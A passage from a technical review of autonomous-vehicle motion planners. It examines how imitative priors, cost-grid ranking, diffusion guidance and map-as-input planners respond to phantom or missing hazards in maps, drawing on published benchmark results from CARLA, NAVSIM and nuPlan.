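The veto also assumes that the prior can recognise an implausible trajectory in any scene. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, using CARLA roads unlike those in training, such as roundabouts, hills and oddly angled turns. For each planner, they collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and examined the planner's scores four seconds before the crash. The deep imitative model's log q gave no usable warning. This suggests that the veto is least reliable once a phantom hazard has pushed the car into the opposite lane.

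Their remedy, robust imitative planning, trains several copies of the density model on different random samples of the data. The copies' outputs tend to differ more in unfamiliar scenes. One version of the planner scores each trajectory by the lowest log q that any copy gives it, and another uses the average. High variance in log q across the copies also gave useful warning of crashes. In an adaptive version, high variance triggers a request for a human driver to take over, and the model then learns from what the driver does.

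On hills, the success rate rose from 70% with a single model to 88% with the worst-case score and 98% with the average. On roundabouts, it rose from 20% to 42% and 38% respectively, so the car still failed in most runs. The gains on odd turns, from 74% to 87% and 84%, are within the reported errors. All runs were closed-loop, but Filos and colleagues assumed that the supplied goals and the car's position were accurate. They did not use a cost map.

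Adding a hazard map to this planner would be simple, because the map gives a trajectory the same cost whichever copy scores it. For the same reason, errors in the map do not affect the variance between the copies' scores. If log q for a swerve is −3, −3 and −6 under three copies, subtracting the cost of a phantom hazard from all three leaves the variance unchanged. The alarm can respond when a bad map leads the car towards an unfamiliar trajectory, but it cannot show whether a hazard marked on the map is real.

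Planning for the worst case can also lead to a bad choice when the map is right. In the pothole scene, suppose every copy agrees that staying in the lane totals 5. With the three values above, swerving totals 4 on average and 6 in the worst case, so the averaging planner swerves and the worst-case planner drives into the pothole. If the map is wrong and there is no pothole, the worst-case planner makes the better choice. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a planner that distrusts unusual trajectories can fail to avoid real hazards for the same reason it ignores false ones.

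### A prior that knows about the hazards

Some evidence on maps with naturally occurring errors comes from off-road robots. In *Hybrid Imitative Planning with Geometric and Predictive Costs in Off-road Environments*, Dashora, Shin and colleagues (2021) combined a deep imitative model with a lidar cost map on a simulated four-wheeled robot. Tall grass returns many lidar points, so it can look like a solid obstacle (a phantom hazard), and bushes and rocks shorter than the grass can be missing from the map.

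The planner chooses the trajectory with the lowest value of

C_goal + (1 − φ)(−log q) + φ ΣC_map

where C_goal is a penalty for not moving towards the destination and φ sets the balance between the prior and the map. At φ = 0 the robot ignores the map, and at φ = 1 it ignores the prior. Dashora and colleagues tried a range of values and got the best success rate at 0.75, though several others also worked well. At 0.75 the map counts three times as much as the prior, the equivalent of λ = 3. This was the best setting for a lidar map with that map's usual faults, so a feed with different faults would probably need a different value.

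Each method made 300 runs in a familiar area and 300 in an area with new obstacles, with the same starts and goals. The combination succeeded over 10% more often than the next-best method in the familiar area, and over 80% more often with new obstacles. The gain with new obstacles came mainly from the map correcting the prior, because the lidar map showed obstacles, such as painted walls, that the learned model did not recognise. The gain in the familiar area is better evidence that a prior can make up for a faulty map, because the map still misrepresented grass and bushes there. Neither figure separates the kinds of map error or measures their size.

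The robot's prior also suited the job because it learned from more than 200,000 examples of random driving, from which the program had removed every collision. This kept trajectories through passable grass in the data and excluded those that ended in a bush. The prior also used a colour and depth camera, so it would not always make the same mistakes as the lidar map. A car's prior trained on drivers who never met a pothole cannot correct a pothole map in the same way.

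Dashora and colleagues also limited the map's influence. They scaled it so that its total over a trajectory's ten points could not exceed 64, the upper limit on log q in their model. The penalty for an implausible trajectory has no upper limit, so the prior still allows plausible detours but can outweigh any map when a trajectory is implausible enough. With potholes at a cost of 1,000, there would be no guarantee that the prior could outweigh the map.

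The published scaling replaces each cell's value with its exponential, divides by the sum of the exponentials over the whole map and multiplies by 6.4, so the cells always add up to 6.4. If one severe hazard fills a single cell and a phantom of equal severity appears in another, the real hazard's cost falls by almost half. The robot could then be more likely to drive over the real hazard, even if the phantom is well away from its path. This follows from the formula as printed, but Dashora and colleagues did not test it.

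Their robot chooses from a list of 200 trajectories once a second, which is much faster than gradient ascent. Filos and colleagues had found that choosing from a list of 64 was about 20 times faster and worked as well in familiar scenes, but noticeably worse in unfamiliar ones. Even with a correct map, a fixed list may lack a trajectory that fits between two hazards, in which case the planner has to cross one or stop.

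Two papers from 2026 use other kinds of score and search. *G2DP* guides a diffusion planner with a grid over space and time. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues) keeps an existing planner and searches for trajectories that a learned scorer rates more highly than the planner's own proposals. The search uses the cross-entropy method, which samples candidates, keeps the best and samples again near those. This approach needs no retraining. It improved results across seven planners and reached 94.7 out of 100 on the first version of NAVSIM.

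An engineer could subtract a hazard map from such a score as easily as from log q. The optimiser's curse would then apply to errors in the scorer as well as in the map. A learned score also does not necessarily measure how likely an expert is to drive a trajectory. Unless the scorer was trained on strange trajectories with low ratings, it may not penalise those that a bad map makes attractive.

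## Planners that use a cost grid to rank or steer trajectories

Some planners use a cost grid to choose among finished trajectories. Others use it to guide a diffusion model as it generates one. In the published tests, the grid came from the planner's own predictions, a road map or hand-written rules, and no experimenter deliberately damaged it. But experimenters did vary the source of the grid, the way the planner adds up its cells and the strength of the guidance, and the results give some idea of how an inaccurate grid would affect planning.

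### Ranking with a learned grid

Zeng and colleagues built a planner that has no separate imitation prior and chooses among sampled trajectories using only the cost grid. The network learns from human driving to give the driver's own path a lower cost than randomly sampled alternatives. The required cost gap grows with an alternative's distance from the driver's path, and it is larger still for alternatives that hit another vehicle or break a traffic rule. The trained network outputs seven grids half a second apart, with 20 cm cells and costs between −1,000 and 1,000.

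Zeng and colleagues also tried a hand-made grid with the same trajectory sampling method. It gave possible roads a cost of 0, detected objects 255 and everything else 100. In open-loop tests, 2.21% of plans made with this grid would have hit another vehicle within three seconds, compared with 0.78% for the learned grid. The hand-made grid also used detections and forecasts, so the gap probably comes more from the costs themselves than from which objects each grid contained.

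Later planners changed what went into the grid. *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (Philion and Fidler, 2020) predicted it from cameras alone and used it to score 1,000 template trajectories. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Sadat, Casas and colleagues, 2020) used predicted occupancy, the probability that something will be in a cell at a given moment, directly as a cost. This keeps the plan consistent with the car's perception, but the planner also treats any vehicle detected by mistake as a real hazard. *MP3* (Casas, Sadat and Urtasun, 2021) also predicted the road layout instead of using a stored map. ST-P3, a camera-based planner from 2022, combines hand-written costs with a learned one, according to Qiu and colleagues.

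### Changing the source of the map

Qiu and colleagues compared several maps within one existing planner, WoTE, which scores 256 fixed trajectories. They left WoTE unchanged and added a network that predicts their four-layer map on a 64 by 64 grid. At each point of a trajectory, the program adds the three hazard layers and subtracts the fourth layer, drivability. It averages the results to get c, then adds the penalty from earlier, λ log(1 − σ(c)), to WoTE's own score.

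This penalty is almost flat when c is well below zero. When c is high, the penalty is close to λc, so a phantom hazard lowers a trajectory's score roughly in proportion to c.

The layers also hold logits, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of the probabilities p. A cell with a 99% chance of containing an obstacle has a logit of 4.6, and one with a 99.99% chance has a logit of 9.2. Overconfidence in the map can therefore double the cost of a phantom hazard while raising its probability by less than one percentage point.

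The comparison used NAVSIM, with scores out of 100. Hard scenes are those where WoTE scored below 70 without a map, and easy scenes are those where it scored at least 90.

| Map | All scenes | Hard (990) | Medium (2,961) | Easy (8,196) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.29 | 24.18 | 85.74 | 96.95 |
| Rule-made | 89.36 | 39.27 | 85.89 | 96.66 |
| Learned | 89.07 | 56.47 | 83.63 | 94.62 |
| Both added | 88.88 | – | – | – |

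The learned map scored 17.2 points higher than the rule-made one on hard scenes and, by the paper's figure, 2.4 points lower on easy scenes. The rule-made map still has the higher average because easy scenes are eight times as common as hard ones. The breakdown is approximate, since the two printed scores for easy scenes differ by only 2.0 points and the learned map's scores for the three groups average 88.8 instead of 89.07.

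Grouping the scenes into hard and easy by WoTE's own score without a map probably exaggerates this contrast. Almost any change of trajectory could help in scenes where WoTE had already failed and hurt in those where it had scored nearly full marks. A map that overrode WoTE more often would therefore also gain on hard scenes and lose on easy ones. This is unlikely to explain the whole 32-point gain over no map, but it may explain part of the learned map's advantage over the rule-made one.

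Changing the source of the map affects scores in individual scenes much more than the averages suggest. Qiu and colleagues calculated that choosing the better of the two maps in every scene, with hindsight, would score 91.78. Doubling this figure and subtracting the two maps' average scores gives a mean absolute difference of 5.1 points per scene. The averages differ by only 0.3 points because most of the gains and losses cancel.

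Adding the two maps gave a lower score than using either alone. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the maps encode different preferences and that their sum disturbs the ranking. Another possible reason is that an obstacle marked on both maps gets a higher cost, much as if λ were raised for that obstacle. An engineer who adds a roadworks feed to a predicted map could have the same problem even if both are accurate.

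The learned map also depends on the planner. Its training labels were a slightly blurred version of WoTE's picture of the scene, so the map can repeat WoTE's mistakes. When Qiu and colleagues removed these labels and trained the map only through its effect on planning, the score was 89.11, about the same as before. The average score is therefore weak evidence of whether the layers match the objects they are named after.

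Qiu and colleagues' results show that the choice of trajectory can depend heavily on the map. But they did not damage either map or measure its error against a correct one, so their results don't show how much a given amount of noise or misplacement would worsen the planner's performance.

### Changing the list of trajectories

A grid covers many places that the car cannot reach in the next few seconds. Abouelazm and colleagues argue that learning costs for all of them leaves too little training for the places it can reach. Their planner learns costs only for 512 sampled trajectories that the car could physically drive. In open-loop tests on nuScenes, its plans had an average collision rate of 0.07%, compared with 0.71% for ST-P3. The two planners differ in many other ways, but the training objective seems to matter. The collision rate of Abouelazm and colleagues' planner rose to 0.12% when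 they trained it with an objective like ST-P3's, and to 0.33% with one like that of Zeng and colleagues.

They also tested the planner on recordings from Germany without retraining it. On nuScenes, an unsafe trajectory had a higher cost than a safe one 86% of the time. This fell to 63% in Germany, compared with 50% for random guessing, so the learned costs became less reliable on unfamiliar roads without anyone adding errors to them. The average collision rate rose to 0.68%, still well below the 2.73% of SparseDrive, a planner that outputs trajectories directly. The roads, cameras and traffic had all changed, so worse costs may not account for the whole rise.

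Costs in this planner run from 0 to 100. The outside signal described earlier is a number E between 0 and 1, which changes a cost C at one moment to (1 − E)C + 100E. Because costs are capped and the planner by default averages them over time, a false warning at one moment cannot dominate the cost of a long trajectory. But a false warning with E = 1 throughout the trajectory raises the average to 100, regardless of what the network had learned about that trajectory.

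Another way to improve a list of candidate trajectories is to add small variations of the best ones. Sural and Rajkumar (*DriveSafer*, 2026) took a diffusion planner's top trajectory and varied its heading and speed by 5% and its sideways position by less than a metre. They added the planner's second and third choices, scored all the alternatives using a road map and the predicted positions of other road users, and picked the safest. They also trained the planner with extra penalties for leaving the road, coming too close to others and moving abruptly.

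Out of 12,146 NAVSIM scenes, the number that scored zero fell from 653 to 340, and the number in which the car left the permitted road area fell from 448 to 154. These totals combine the effects of the new training and the new selection step, so it is unclear how much the map helped while driving.

Sural and Rajkumar assume that the car knows its position to within a fraction of a lane, which they consider reasonable for many modern autonomous vehicles. The method needs this accuracy because its alternative trajectories are less than a metre apart. If the car's estimated position is half a metre too far left, a trajectory along the kerb could appear to be safely inside the lane. The NAVSIM test probably could not reveal such an error, because the benchmark most likely judges off-road driving with the same map as the planner.

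Generating better candidate trajectories does not guarantee that a planner will select a better one. Pei, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ExecDiffuser*, simulated every candidate for eight seconds from the same starting point to find out which would have scored best. After they improved the model that generates candidates, the best available score rose from 90.33 to 91.36, but the average score of the trajectories picked by the unchanged selector fell from 89.82 to 89.64. The regret, which is the gap between these two scores, therefore grew from 0.51 to 1.72.

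Pei and colleagues then changed only the selector, keeping the list of candidates fixed. A selector trained to imitate human driving found the best candidate 56.4% of the time. A hand-written cost, which includes road boundaries, route and predicted collisions, found it 68.9% of the time, and a learned selector 86.6%. The corresponding regrets were 2.50, 1.82 and 0.62. In this test, poor ranking lost more than the improved generator had gained, even with unaltered inputs. A longer list also gives map errors more chances to make a worse candidate rank first, through the optimiser's curse.

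The planner also rejects any candidate that leaves the road or is about to hit a predicted vehicle. It wrongly accepted plans at a rate of 2.70% overall and 5.14% at junctions with a blocked view. A vehicle hidden behind a building is a naturally occurring omitted hazard, and ranking cannot penalise a trajectory for a hazard missing from its data.

### Steering a diffusion model

Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*, describe a diffusion model for driving called Diffusion Planner. To steer it, they aim for trajectories x drawn from

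p(x) ∝ q(x) exp(−E(x))

where q is the distribution of trajectories that the model learned and E, the energy, is a cost that the user supplies. This has the same form as the deep imitative model's combination of prior and map cost. But the diffusion model does not calculate q(x) for a finished trajectory. At each step, it estimates which small change would make the half-finished trajectory more plausible, and guidance adds a push down the slope of E.

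Zheng and colleagues used energies for speed, comfort, distance from other vehicles and distance outside the lane. They calculated these directly from positions, without a grid, but the method works with any cost that has a usable gradient. Users can apply the energies in any combination without retraining the planner.

In one of their illustrated scenes, another vehicle approached the car from behind, and guidance based on collisions alone pushed the car off the road to avoid it. When they added the cost for leaving the lane, the car stayed on the road and still avoided the vehicle. The collision cost had worked as intended in the first case, but nothing in the guidance represented the road edge. The model had learned from drivers who stay on the road, but that wasn't enough to keep the car there. A supplied map that shows the vehicles correctly but lacks the off-road layer could presumably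 cause the same failure. This is a single scene, so it doesn't provide a failure rate.

*G2DP* (2026) uses a grid for the guidance. One network predicts the occupancy of each cell at 30 moments, a tenth of a second apart. The grid covers 100 by 100 metres with 25 cm cells. A second grid, R, gives low costs to cells that are close to the planned route and further along it. The planner combines them as

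ψ = 0.95 × occupancy + 0.05 × R

At each moment, the program places a rectangle the size of the car on the grid. It takes the 15 highest costs among the roughly 190 cells inside and averages them. The energy E is the sum of these averages over all 30 moments. The guided update is then

∇log p*(x) = ∇log p(x) − λ∇E(x)

where the first term on the right is the diffusion model's own correction and λ, called the guidance scale, plays the part of the cost weight. The engineers trained the diffusion model and the occupancy network separately and connected them only for driving, so the diffusion model had no chance to learn how reliable the grid was.

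Without the small weight on R, the planner braked too cautiously, and other vehicles hit it from behind more often in dense traffic. Those vehicles followed their recorded paths and could not brake for the car, so the test probably made the problem look worse than it would be on a road. Even so, the result shows that a planner can favor stopping too much when its grid contains only hazards.

The grid raised the planner's closed-loop score on a set of difficult nuPlan scenes from 76.70 to 80.05. Distance-based guidance like that of Zheng and colleagues lowered the score to 74.74, even though it used the exact future positions of the other vehicles. It also lowered the comfort score by ten points, which suggests that it caused abrupt movements. In this comparison, the grid's smoother cost worked better than the harsher distance-based one despite relying on imperfect predictions. An error that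 creates a steep false edge on a map may therefore do more harm than a larger but smoother error.

The planner also did well on data unlike its training data. On DeepScenario, a set of urban traffic scenes recorded by drones, it scored 81.33 for avoiding collisions, compared with 70.34 for Diffusion Planner. The occupancy grid probably contained more errors in these scenes than in familiar ones, but *G2DP* reports no measure of them, and the two planners also differ in ways other than the grid.

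### How much one wrong cell can do

The rule for combining cells under the car determines how much influence a single wrong cell has. *G2DP* compares several rules on an ordinary set of nuPlan scenes and on the difficult set. The second and third columns below use simple arithmetic to show the combined cost at one moment when each marked cell has a cost of 1 and the rest of the grid is zero.

| Rule for the cells under the car | One phantom cell | Hazard covering 15 cells | Score, ordinary scenes | Score, difficult scenes |
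|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst cell | 1 | 1 | 90.58 | 76.84 |
| Mean of worst 5 | 0.20 | 1 | 90.71 | 77.73 |
| Mean of worst 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 91.25 | 79.88 |
| Mean of worst 15 | 0.07 | 1 | 92.26 | 80.05 |
| Mean of worst 20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 91.68 | 78.71 |
| Mean of all 190 | 0.005 | 0.08 | 86.33 | 77.07 |

The worst-cell rule gives one false cell the same cost as a vehicle that overlaps the car's whole footprint, and the push on the trajectory depends entirely on the slope at that cell. Averaging all the cells leaves a false cell with almost no effect, but it also removes 92% of the cost of a real obstacle under one corner of the car. Averaging only the worst 15 cells keeps that obstacle's full cost and reduces the cost of a single false cell to a fifteenth of its full value.

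On the difficult scenes, the worst-cell rule and the mean of all cells were barely better than no guidance, which scored 76.70. The mean may have done poorly partly because its costs are so small. A much larger guidance scale might have compensated for this, so the comparison may partly reflect differences in guidance strength. *G2DP* attributes the worst-cell rule's weak result to errors in individual cells of the predicted grid, which is plausible, but no test deliberately added such errors.

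The best rule for vehicles may not be right for potholes. A pothole half a metre across covers four cells of this grid, so averaging the worst 15 cells gives it only 27% of its proper cost. An engineer could multiply pothole costs by almost four, but that would also raise the cost of phantom potholes. The rectangle also includes the space between the wheels, so the planner penalises straddling a pothole.

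None of these rules protects against errors that cover many cells. A phantom vehicle on the map has the same cost as a real one, and a vehicle drawn a metre to the left of its true position still covers well over 15 cells, so averaging the worst cells mainly protects against isolated errors.

Among the ranking planners, Zeng and colleagues sum the cost of one cell per time step, so each wrong cell on the trajectory counts in full, although each cell's cost is limited to between −1,000 and 1,000. Qiu and colleagues average the cost over the trajectory's points, which reduces the effect of one wrong cell but also of a brief real hazard. Both planners read the grid only at separate points. At 40 km/h, points half a second apart are 5.6 metres apart, so a small pothole can fall between two of them and add nothing to the trajectory's cost, even if the map is correct.

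### Strength and timing of the push

*G2DP* worked best with a guidance scale of 0.5 in closed-loop tests on the difficult nuPlan scenes with reactive traffic. A scale of 0.2 gave smaller gains, and scales of 0.8 or more tended to lower the score. Doubling every cost in the grid would have the same effect as doubling the scale to 1, which is in the harmful range. A planner with a scale of 0.5 can therefore tolerate little overestimation of the costs in its map.

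The planner generates a trajectory in ten steps, and the grid worked best when it acted only at steps 8 and 9. Starting at step 6 did not help and could lower the score. *G2DP* explains that the early steps settle the overall manoeuvre, and that steering then can disrupt it. Late steering can mainly adjust the details. It should also limit the damage from a phantom hazard, which could shift the car within its lane but would be less likely to cause a complete lane change. But the planner replans as it drives, so a persistent phantom could cause several small shifts in the same direction.

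Another reason to wait is that *G2DP* calculates the energy from the half-finished trajectory, which is still noisy. If a point is two metres from where it will end up, the program reads a cost two metres from the relevant cell, so the effect is much like using a misplaced map, even if the map is perfect. Zheng and colleagues reduce this problem by having the model predict the finished trajectory at each step and calculating the cost for that prediction.

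In experiments with a simulated robot arm, Kaplan and Erkent (2026), in *Sum of Costs Diffusion with Dynamic Guidance for Motion Planning*, compared costs calculated for the noisy trajectory with costs calculated for the predicted final one. Using the predicted trajectory raised success rates on three test sets from 89–92% to 94–97%. The obstacle positions were accurate throughout, so the gain came from applying the cost to the right trajectory.

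In the same experiments, however, guidance worked better when it started early. The arm succeeded on 90.9% of problems when guidance acted only during the last 32 of 256 steps, on 96.2% when it acted throughout, and on 96.9% when a rule chose the starting step for each problem. The difference from *G2DP* likely has two causes. The robot planner uses predicted final trajectories, and it generates 500 trajectories for each problem but needs only one that avoids every obstacle, so it can still succeed if guidance ruins some of them. Late guidance therefore suits one driving planner, but other diffusion planners may need a different schedule.

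### How ranking and steering fail

In the earlier pothole scene, with λ = 1, a ranking planner does not react to a phantom pothole until its cost passes 2, then makes the full swerve. Most small errors therefore don't change its choice of manoeuvre, but near the threshold a small change in the map can switch the plan between no swerve and a full one.

A steering planner has no such threshold, so even a gentle false slope in the cost grid shifts the plan a little. The shifted plan can fall between two sensible manoeuvres. If the car must move a metre sideways to clear a real pothole and the guidance moves it only 40 cm, it ends up closer to oncoming traffic and may still hit the pothole. A ranking planner avoids this failure if its list contains only complete manoeuvres.

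A planner that ranks trajectories can only choose one already on its list, however wrong the map is, and a list taken from human driving will include few that go straight off the road. But even a normal lane change is dangerous when another vehicle is in that lane. If the list contains no safe trajectory, an accurate map cannot help, as in the red-light scene where every SparseDrive proposal entered the junction. Pei and colleagues handle the most obvious of these cases by switching to a controlled emergency manoeuvre when every candidate fails their checks, which happened in 0.68% of the situations they examined. A phantom hazard across the whole road could presumably trigger the same manoeuvre when there is no reason to stop.

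Steering can create a trajectory that was not on any list, which is useful when the right path lies between two stored ones. But it can also produce a trajectory outside the range the model learned, as happened when Zheng and colleagues' car left the road. The diffusion model's own corrections pull the trajectory back towards normal driving, but the guidance can counteract them at every step. If the guidance is applied late, the model has few steps left to correct any errors it introduces.

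The two methods also respond differently to large hazards. Steering depends on the slope of the cost, not its level. In the middle of a wide flooded area where every cell has the same high cost, the slope is zero, so the grid provides no push. The grid does push trajectory points near the edges, but this may slow the car down at the near edge and speed it up at the far edge. A ranking planner would add up the high costs and could choose to stop before the water, if its list includes stopping. These conclusions follow from the formulas, and neither Qiu and colleagues nor *G2DP* tested a flood map.

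With either method, replanning does not fully undo a bad choice. Pei and colleagues let different selectors control the car for a short time, then handed control to the same planner in every case. Later driving scored 0.51 points lower after half a second under the weaker, imitation-based selector than after the same time under their own, and 1.90 points lower after four seconds. After four seconds under the weaker selector, the car returned to safe driving from a poor situation in 75.4% of cases, compared with 85.9% under their own. A brief map error that leads to a similarly poor choice could therefore affect the drive even after the map is right again.

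A planner can also generate several guided trajectories and then rank them. Kaplan and Erkent do this with their 500 robot-arm trajectories, using simple boxes around the obstacles to guide and sort them. They then check for collisions using the obstacles' detailed shapes, so they can catch mistakes caused by the boxes. If a car used the same faulty hazard map for both guidance and ranking, the ranking would favour the trajectories that the guidance had pushed in the wrong direction.

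## Planners that take the map as a network input

A planner that takes the map as a network input has no weight λ that an engineer can lower when they doubt the map. The planner learns how to respond to a wrong map during training, and changing that response usually requires retraining the network.

A planner that takes the map as a network input may ignore it (disuse), so that a correct pothole warning has no effect. It may also follow the map even when the sensors show that the map is wrong (over-reliance), so that the car swerves on a visibly smooth road. Most of the evidence for either failure comes from related inputs, such as road maps, lists of obstacles and turn commands, rather than damaged hazard maps.

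### How training sets the response

A simple calculation shows why accurate training maps encourage over-reliance. Suppose a network estimates a pothole's sideways position by averaging its position on the map, with weight w, and its position according to the cameras, with weight 1 − w. If the two errors are independent and average zero, the weight that minimises the squared error is

w = σ_c² / (σ_c² + σ_m²)

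where σ_c and σ_m are the standard deviations of the camera and map errors in the training data. Let σ_c be half a metre. If the training maps were exact, w is 1 and the network disregards the cameras. A map that puts the pothole two metres too far left then shifts the estimate by the full two metres. If the training maps had errors of about a metre, w is 0.2 and the same mistake shifts the estimate by only 40 cm. But this network also gains little from an accurate map, because 80% of its estimate still comes from the cameras.

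A real network can do more than take a fixed average. It could learn to ignore a map that conflicts sharply with the camera images, but only if its training included such conflicts.

Imitating human drivers can also teach a network to ignore the hazard map. The map is most valuable for dangers that the sensors cannot yet detect, such as a lane closure beyond a bend. If the drivers in the recordings did not know about the closure, they reacted only when they saw it, and a network that imitates them learns to do the same. If a pothole layer is empty throughout training, the network learns nothing about it, because training adjusts each weight on that layer in proportion to its input, which is always zero. The weights keep their random starting values or shrink towards zero, so a pothole marked later could affect the trajectory arbitrarily or not at all. This prediction is based on how networks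 learn, not on a driving test.

The planner in *MAP* (Yin, Kan and Watzenig, 2025) computes one summary of the scene from a road map it predicts from its cameras, and another from its general picture of the surroundings. It combines them with explicit weights, 1 − α for the first and α for the second. A small network calculates α from the car's speed, acceleration, heading and navigation command, so for given values of these inputs, α is the same whether the map is accurate or meaningless.

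An engineer could switch the map off by setting α to 1, but the planner may not drive well on the other summary alone, because training corrected only the trajectory produced from the mixture. In an open-loop competition, the planner had a lower off-road rate than UniV2X, the planner it builds on (0.39% against 0.89%), but a higher collision rate (0.96% against 0.71%). Yin and colleagues did not add errors to the map.

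### When the map hardly affects the score

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) gave a planner called PDM-Open only the car's own recent motion and one piece of map information, the centreline of its route. It scored 86 out of 100 in nuPlan's open-loop test, while three learned planners with much richer inputs scored between 64 and 83.

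For a version of the planner without the motion history, adding the centreline raised the open-loop score from 69 to 85, but the closed-loop score with reactive traffic only from 51 to 54. nuPlan supplies an error-free map, so neither score measures how the planner would handle a map with errors.

Learned planners have improved since then. The best learned planner that Dauner and colleagues tested in closed loop scored 72 with reactive traffic, while their rule-based planner scored 92. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) lists a newer learned planner, CaRL, at 90.6 on the same set of scenarios. Benchmarks have changed too. NAVSIM, for instance, leaves out scenes that a car can handle by keeping its velocity.

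Even so, a planner can do well on NAVSIM without any view of the traffic. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaced the camera input of a planner called DrivoR. One version received a road map with lanes, crossings and stop lines, but no vehicles or traffic-light states. Another received "memories", stored summaries of camera images from earlier drives past the same place. All versions also received the car's own state, including its speed and navigation command. Bench2Drive, the last benchmark in the table, consists of 220 short closed-loop routes in CARLA, each built around a situation such as a vehicle cutting in.

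| Input besides the car's own state | NAVSIM v1 | NAVSIM v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9 | 28.3 | 11.6 |
| Road map | 86.6 | 40.8 | – |
| Memories | 91.1 | 45.0 | 34.7 |
| Cameras | 93.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Cameras and memories | 93.7 | 47.3 | 63.2 |

On the first version of NAVSIM, adding the road map closes two thirds of the score gap between a planner given only the car's own state and one given camera images. Löwens and colleagues explain the high scores partly by the car's initial state. If the human driver has already begun to brake for a red light, the car's speed and acceleration reveal it, and the planner only has to keep braking for four seconds. The planner with memories also drives more cautiously where traffic is usually dense. On Bench2Drive, where routes last longer and all start from a standstill, the memories close less than half the gap. A high NAVSIM score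 is therefore weak evidence that a planner would respond to a map of moving hazards.

Memories may even do harm when the scene has changed. In 21 safety tests with added vehicles in RealEngine, another simulator, the planner scored 28.1 with memories, 39.2 with only the car's own state and 53.8 with cameras. The memories matched the road but contained nothing about the added vehicles, much like a stale map. The drop from 39.2 to 28.1 is consistent with the planner relying too much on its memories, but with so few tests it could be chance.

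Löwens and colleagues also added random errors to the stored positions of the memories and to the car's own position. Errors with standard deviations of 0.75 metres sideways and 1.5 metres along the road, plus a heading error, lowered the NAVSIM score from 91.1 to 86.9. Versions trained with such errors scored between 88 and 89. Under the largest errors tested, the planner trained on accurate positions scored 78.5 and one trained with large errors scored 84.2. The latter did worse when the positions were accurate, a trade-off that also appears in the calculation of w. The score with no memories was 72.9, so even badly misplaced memories were better than none on this benchmark.

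Adding memories to the cameras changed the NAVSIM scores by less than a point. During training, Löwens and colleagues hid the camera input in a fifth of the samples, which forced the network to learn to use the memories. So the small gain more likely means that the cameras already provide the same information than that the network ignores the memories. The researchers misplaced the memories only for the planner without cameras, so the test does not show whether cameras would have limited the damage.

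The planner in *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) did not score measurably better on Bench2Drive with a road map than without one. It receives an exact list of surrounding objects, 20 points along its route and a small image of the road layout. It scored 92.4 with the image and 93.3 without it, with standard deviations of 1.7 and 3.3 points across three training runs, so the image could have raised or lowered the score by a few points. Gerstenecker and colleagues suggest that CARLA's scenes vary too little for the road layout to matter, and they kept the image because they expected realistic traffic to require it. The route points also carry some of the same information as the image.

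They learned more by altering a scene with roadworks, where the list of objects works much like a hazard map. When they moved the roadworks to the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if its own lane were blocked. When they left the warning sign but removed the cones behind it, the planner did not react. The list was correct each time, so the fault was in what the planner had learned. CARLA's roadworks are so alike that the presence of cones was enough to predict a swerve, regardless of their position. A planner like this would probably react to phantom roadworks but make little use of a correction to the position of roadworks.

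In four other scenes, Gerstenecker and colleagues turned the car as if it had begun to pull out around an obstacle while traffic was approaching. When the car's angle reached about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving. The expert in the training data pulled out only when the road was clear, so the planner had learned to treat the angle as a sign that it was safe to go. A brief phantom hazard could therefore make such a planner start to swerve and then continue into oncoming traffic.

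Look's experiment suggests that a learned planner can also leave good information unused. He kept the perception system of UniAD, a well-known driving model, and replaced its learned planner with textbook planners that read UniAD's detected objects, forecasts and road areas. In HUGSIM, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator, UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception system. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the cause could be either perception or planning. But the textbook planner left the route more often in turns, because it explicitly used UniAD's predicted road areas, which often lacked the branch it needed to take.

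### Tests with wrong commands

A navigation command such as "turn left" can also contradict the road, and researchers have tested wrong commands much more directly than wrong hazard maps. In *Evaluating Robustness over High Level Driving Instruction for Autonomous Driving*, Carton, Filliat and colleagues (2021) tested five trained driving programs at CARLA junctions without traffic. They either commanded an impossible direction, such as straight on at a T-junction, or kept sending "follow lane" as if there were no junction. They counted a run as unsafe if the car hit something, left the road or stopped in the middle of the junction.

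| Driving program | Success with correct commands, training town | Unsafe runs with wrong commands |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by Cheating | 100% | 23 of 60 |
| MaRLn | 100% | 13 of 60 |
| Exact scene labels as input | 100% | 35 of 60 |
| Camera images as input | 82% | 16 of 60 |
| Camera images, also trained to label the scene | 90% | 3 of 60 |

The program given exact labels for the road and its markings scored worst on this test, despite a perfect score on the ordinary benchmark. Carton and colleagues suggest that it had never needed anything but the lane lines, which were always visible in its input. When it began to turn as commanded, it had no lines to follow because the road did not exist. The camera-based programs had trained on blurred and rainy images in which the lines sometimes disappeared, so they had learned to use other features such as the pavement. This closely parallels training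 on perfect maps, but Carton and colleagues did not test the explanation separately, and the programs also differed in other ways.

More recent tests have also found planners making little use of an input. In *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the command given to Transfuser, a planner that uses cameras and lidar. On NAVSIM, it scored 84.0 with the correct command, 84.4 with none and 84.7 with random ones. Yet in one roundabout, the command "turn right" made it turn against the traffic. An average score can therefore make a planner seem to ignore an input that still causes a dangerous mistake in some scenes.

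The training commands were unreliable. NAVSIM derives them from the recorded path, so driving straight on through a roundabout can count as a left turn. Training on such commands does little to teach a network to rely on them. When Hua and colleagues supplied a route path and turn-by-turn directions instead, Transfuser's score rose to 85.5, so it could use better navigation information.

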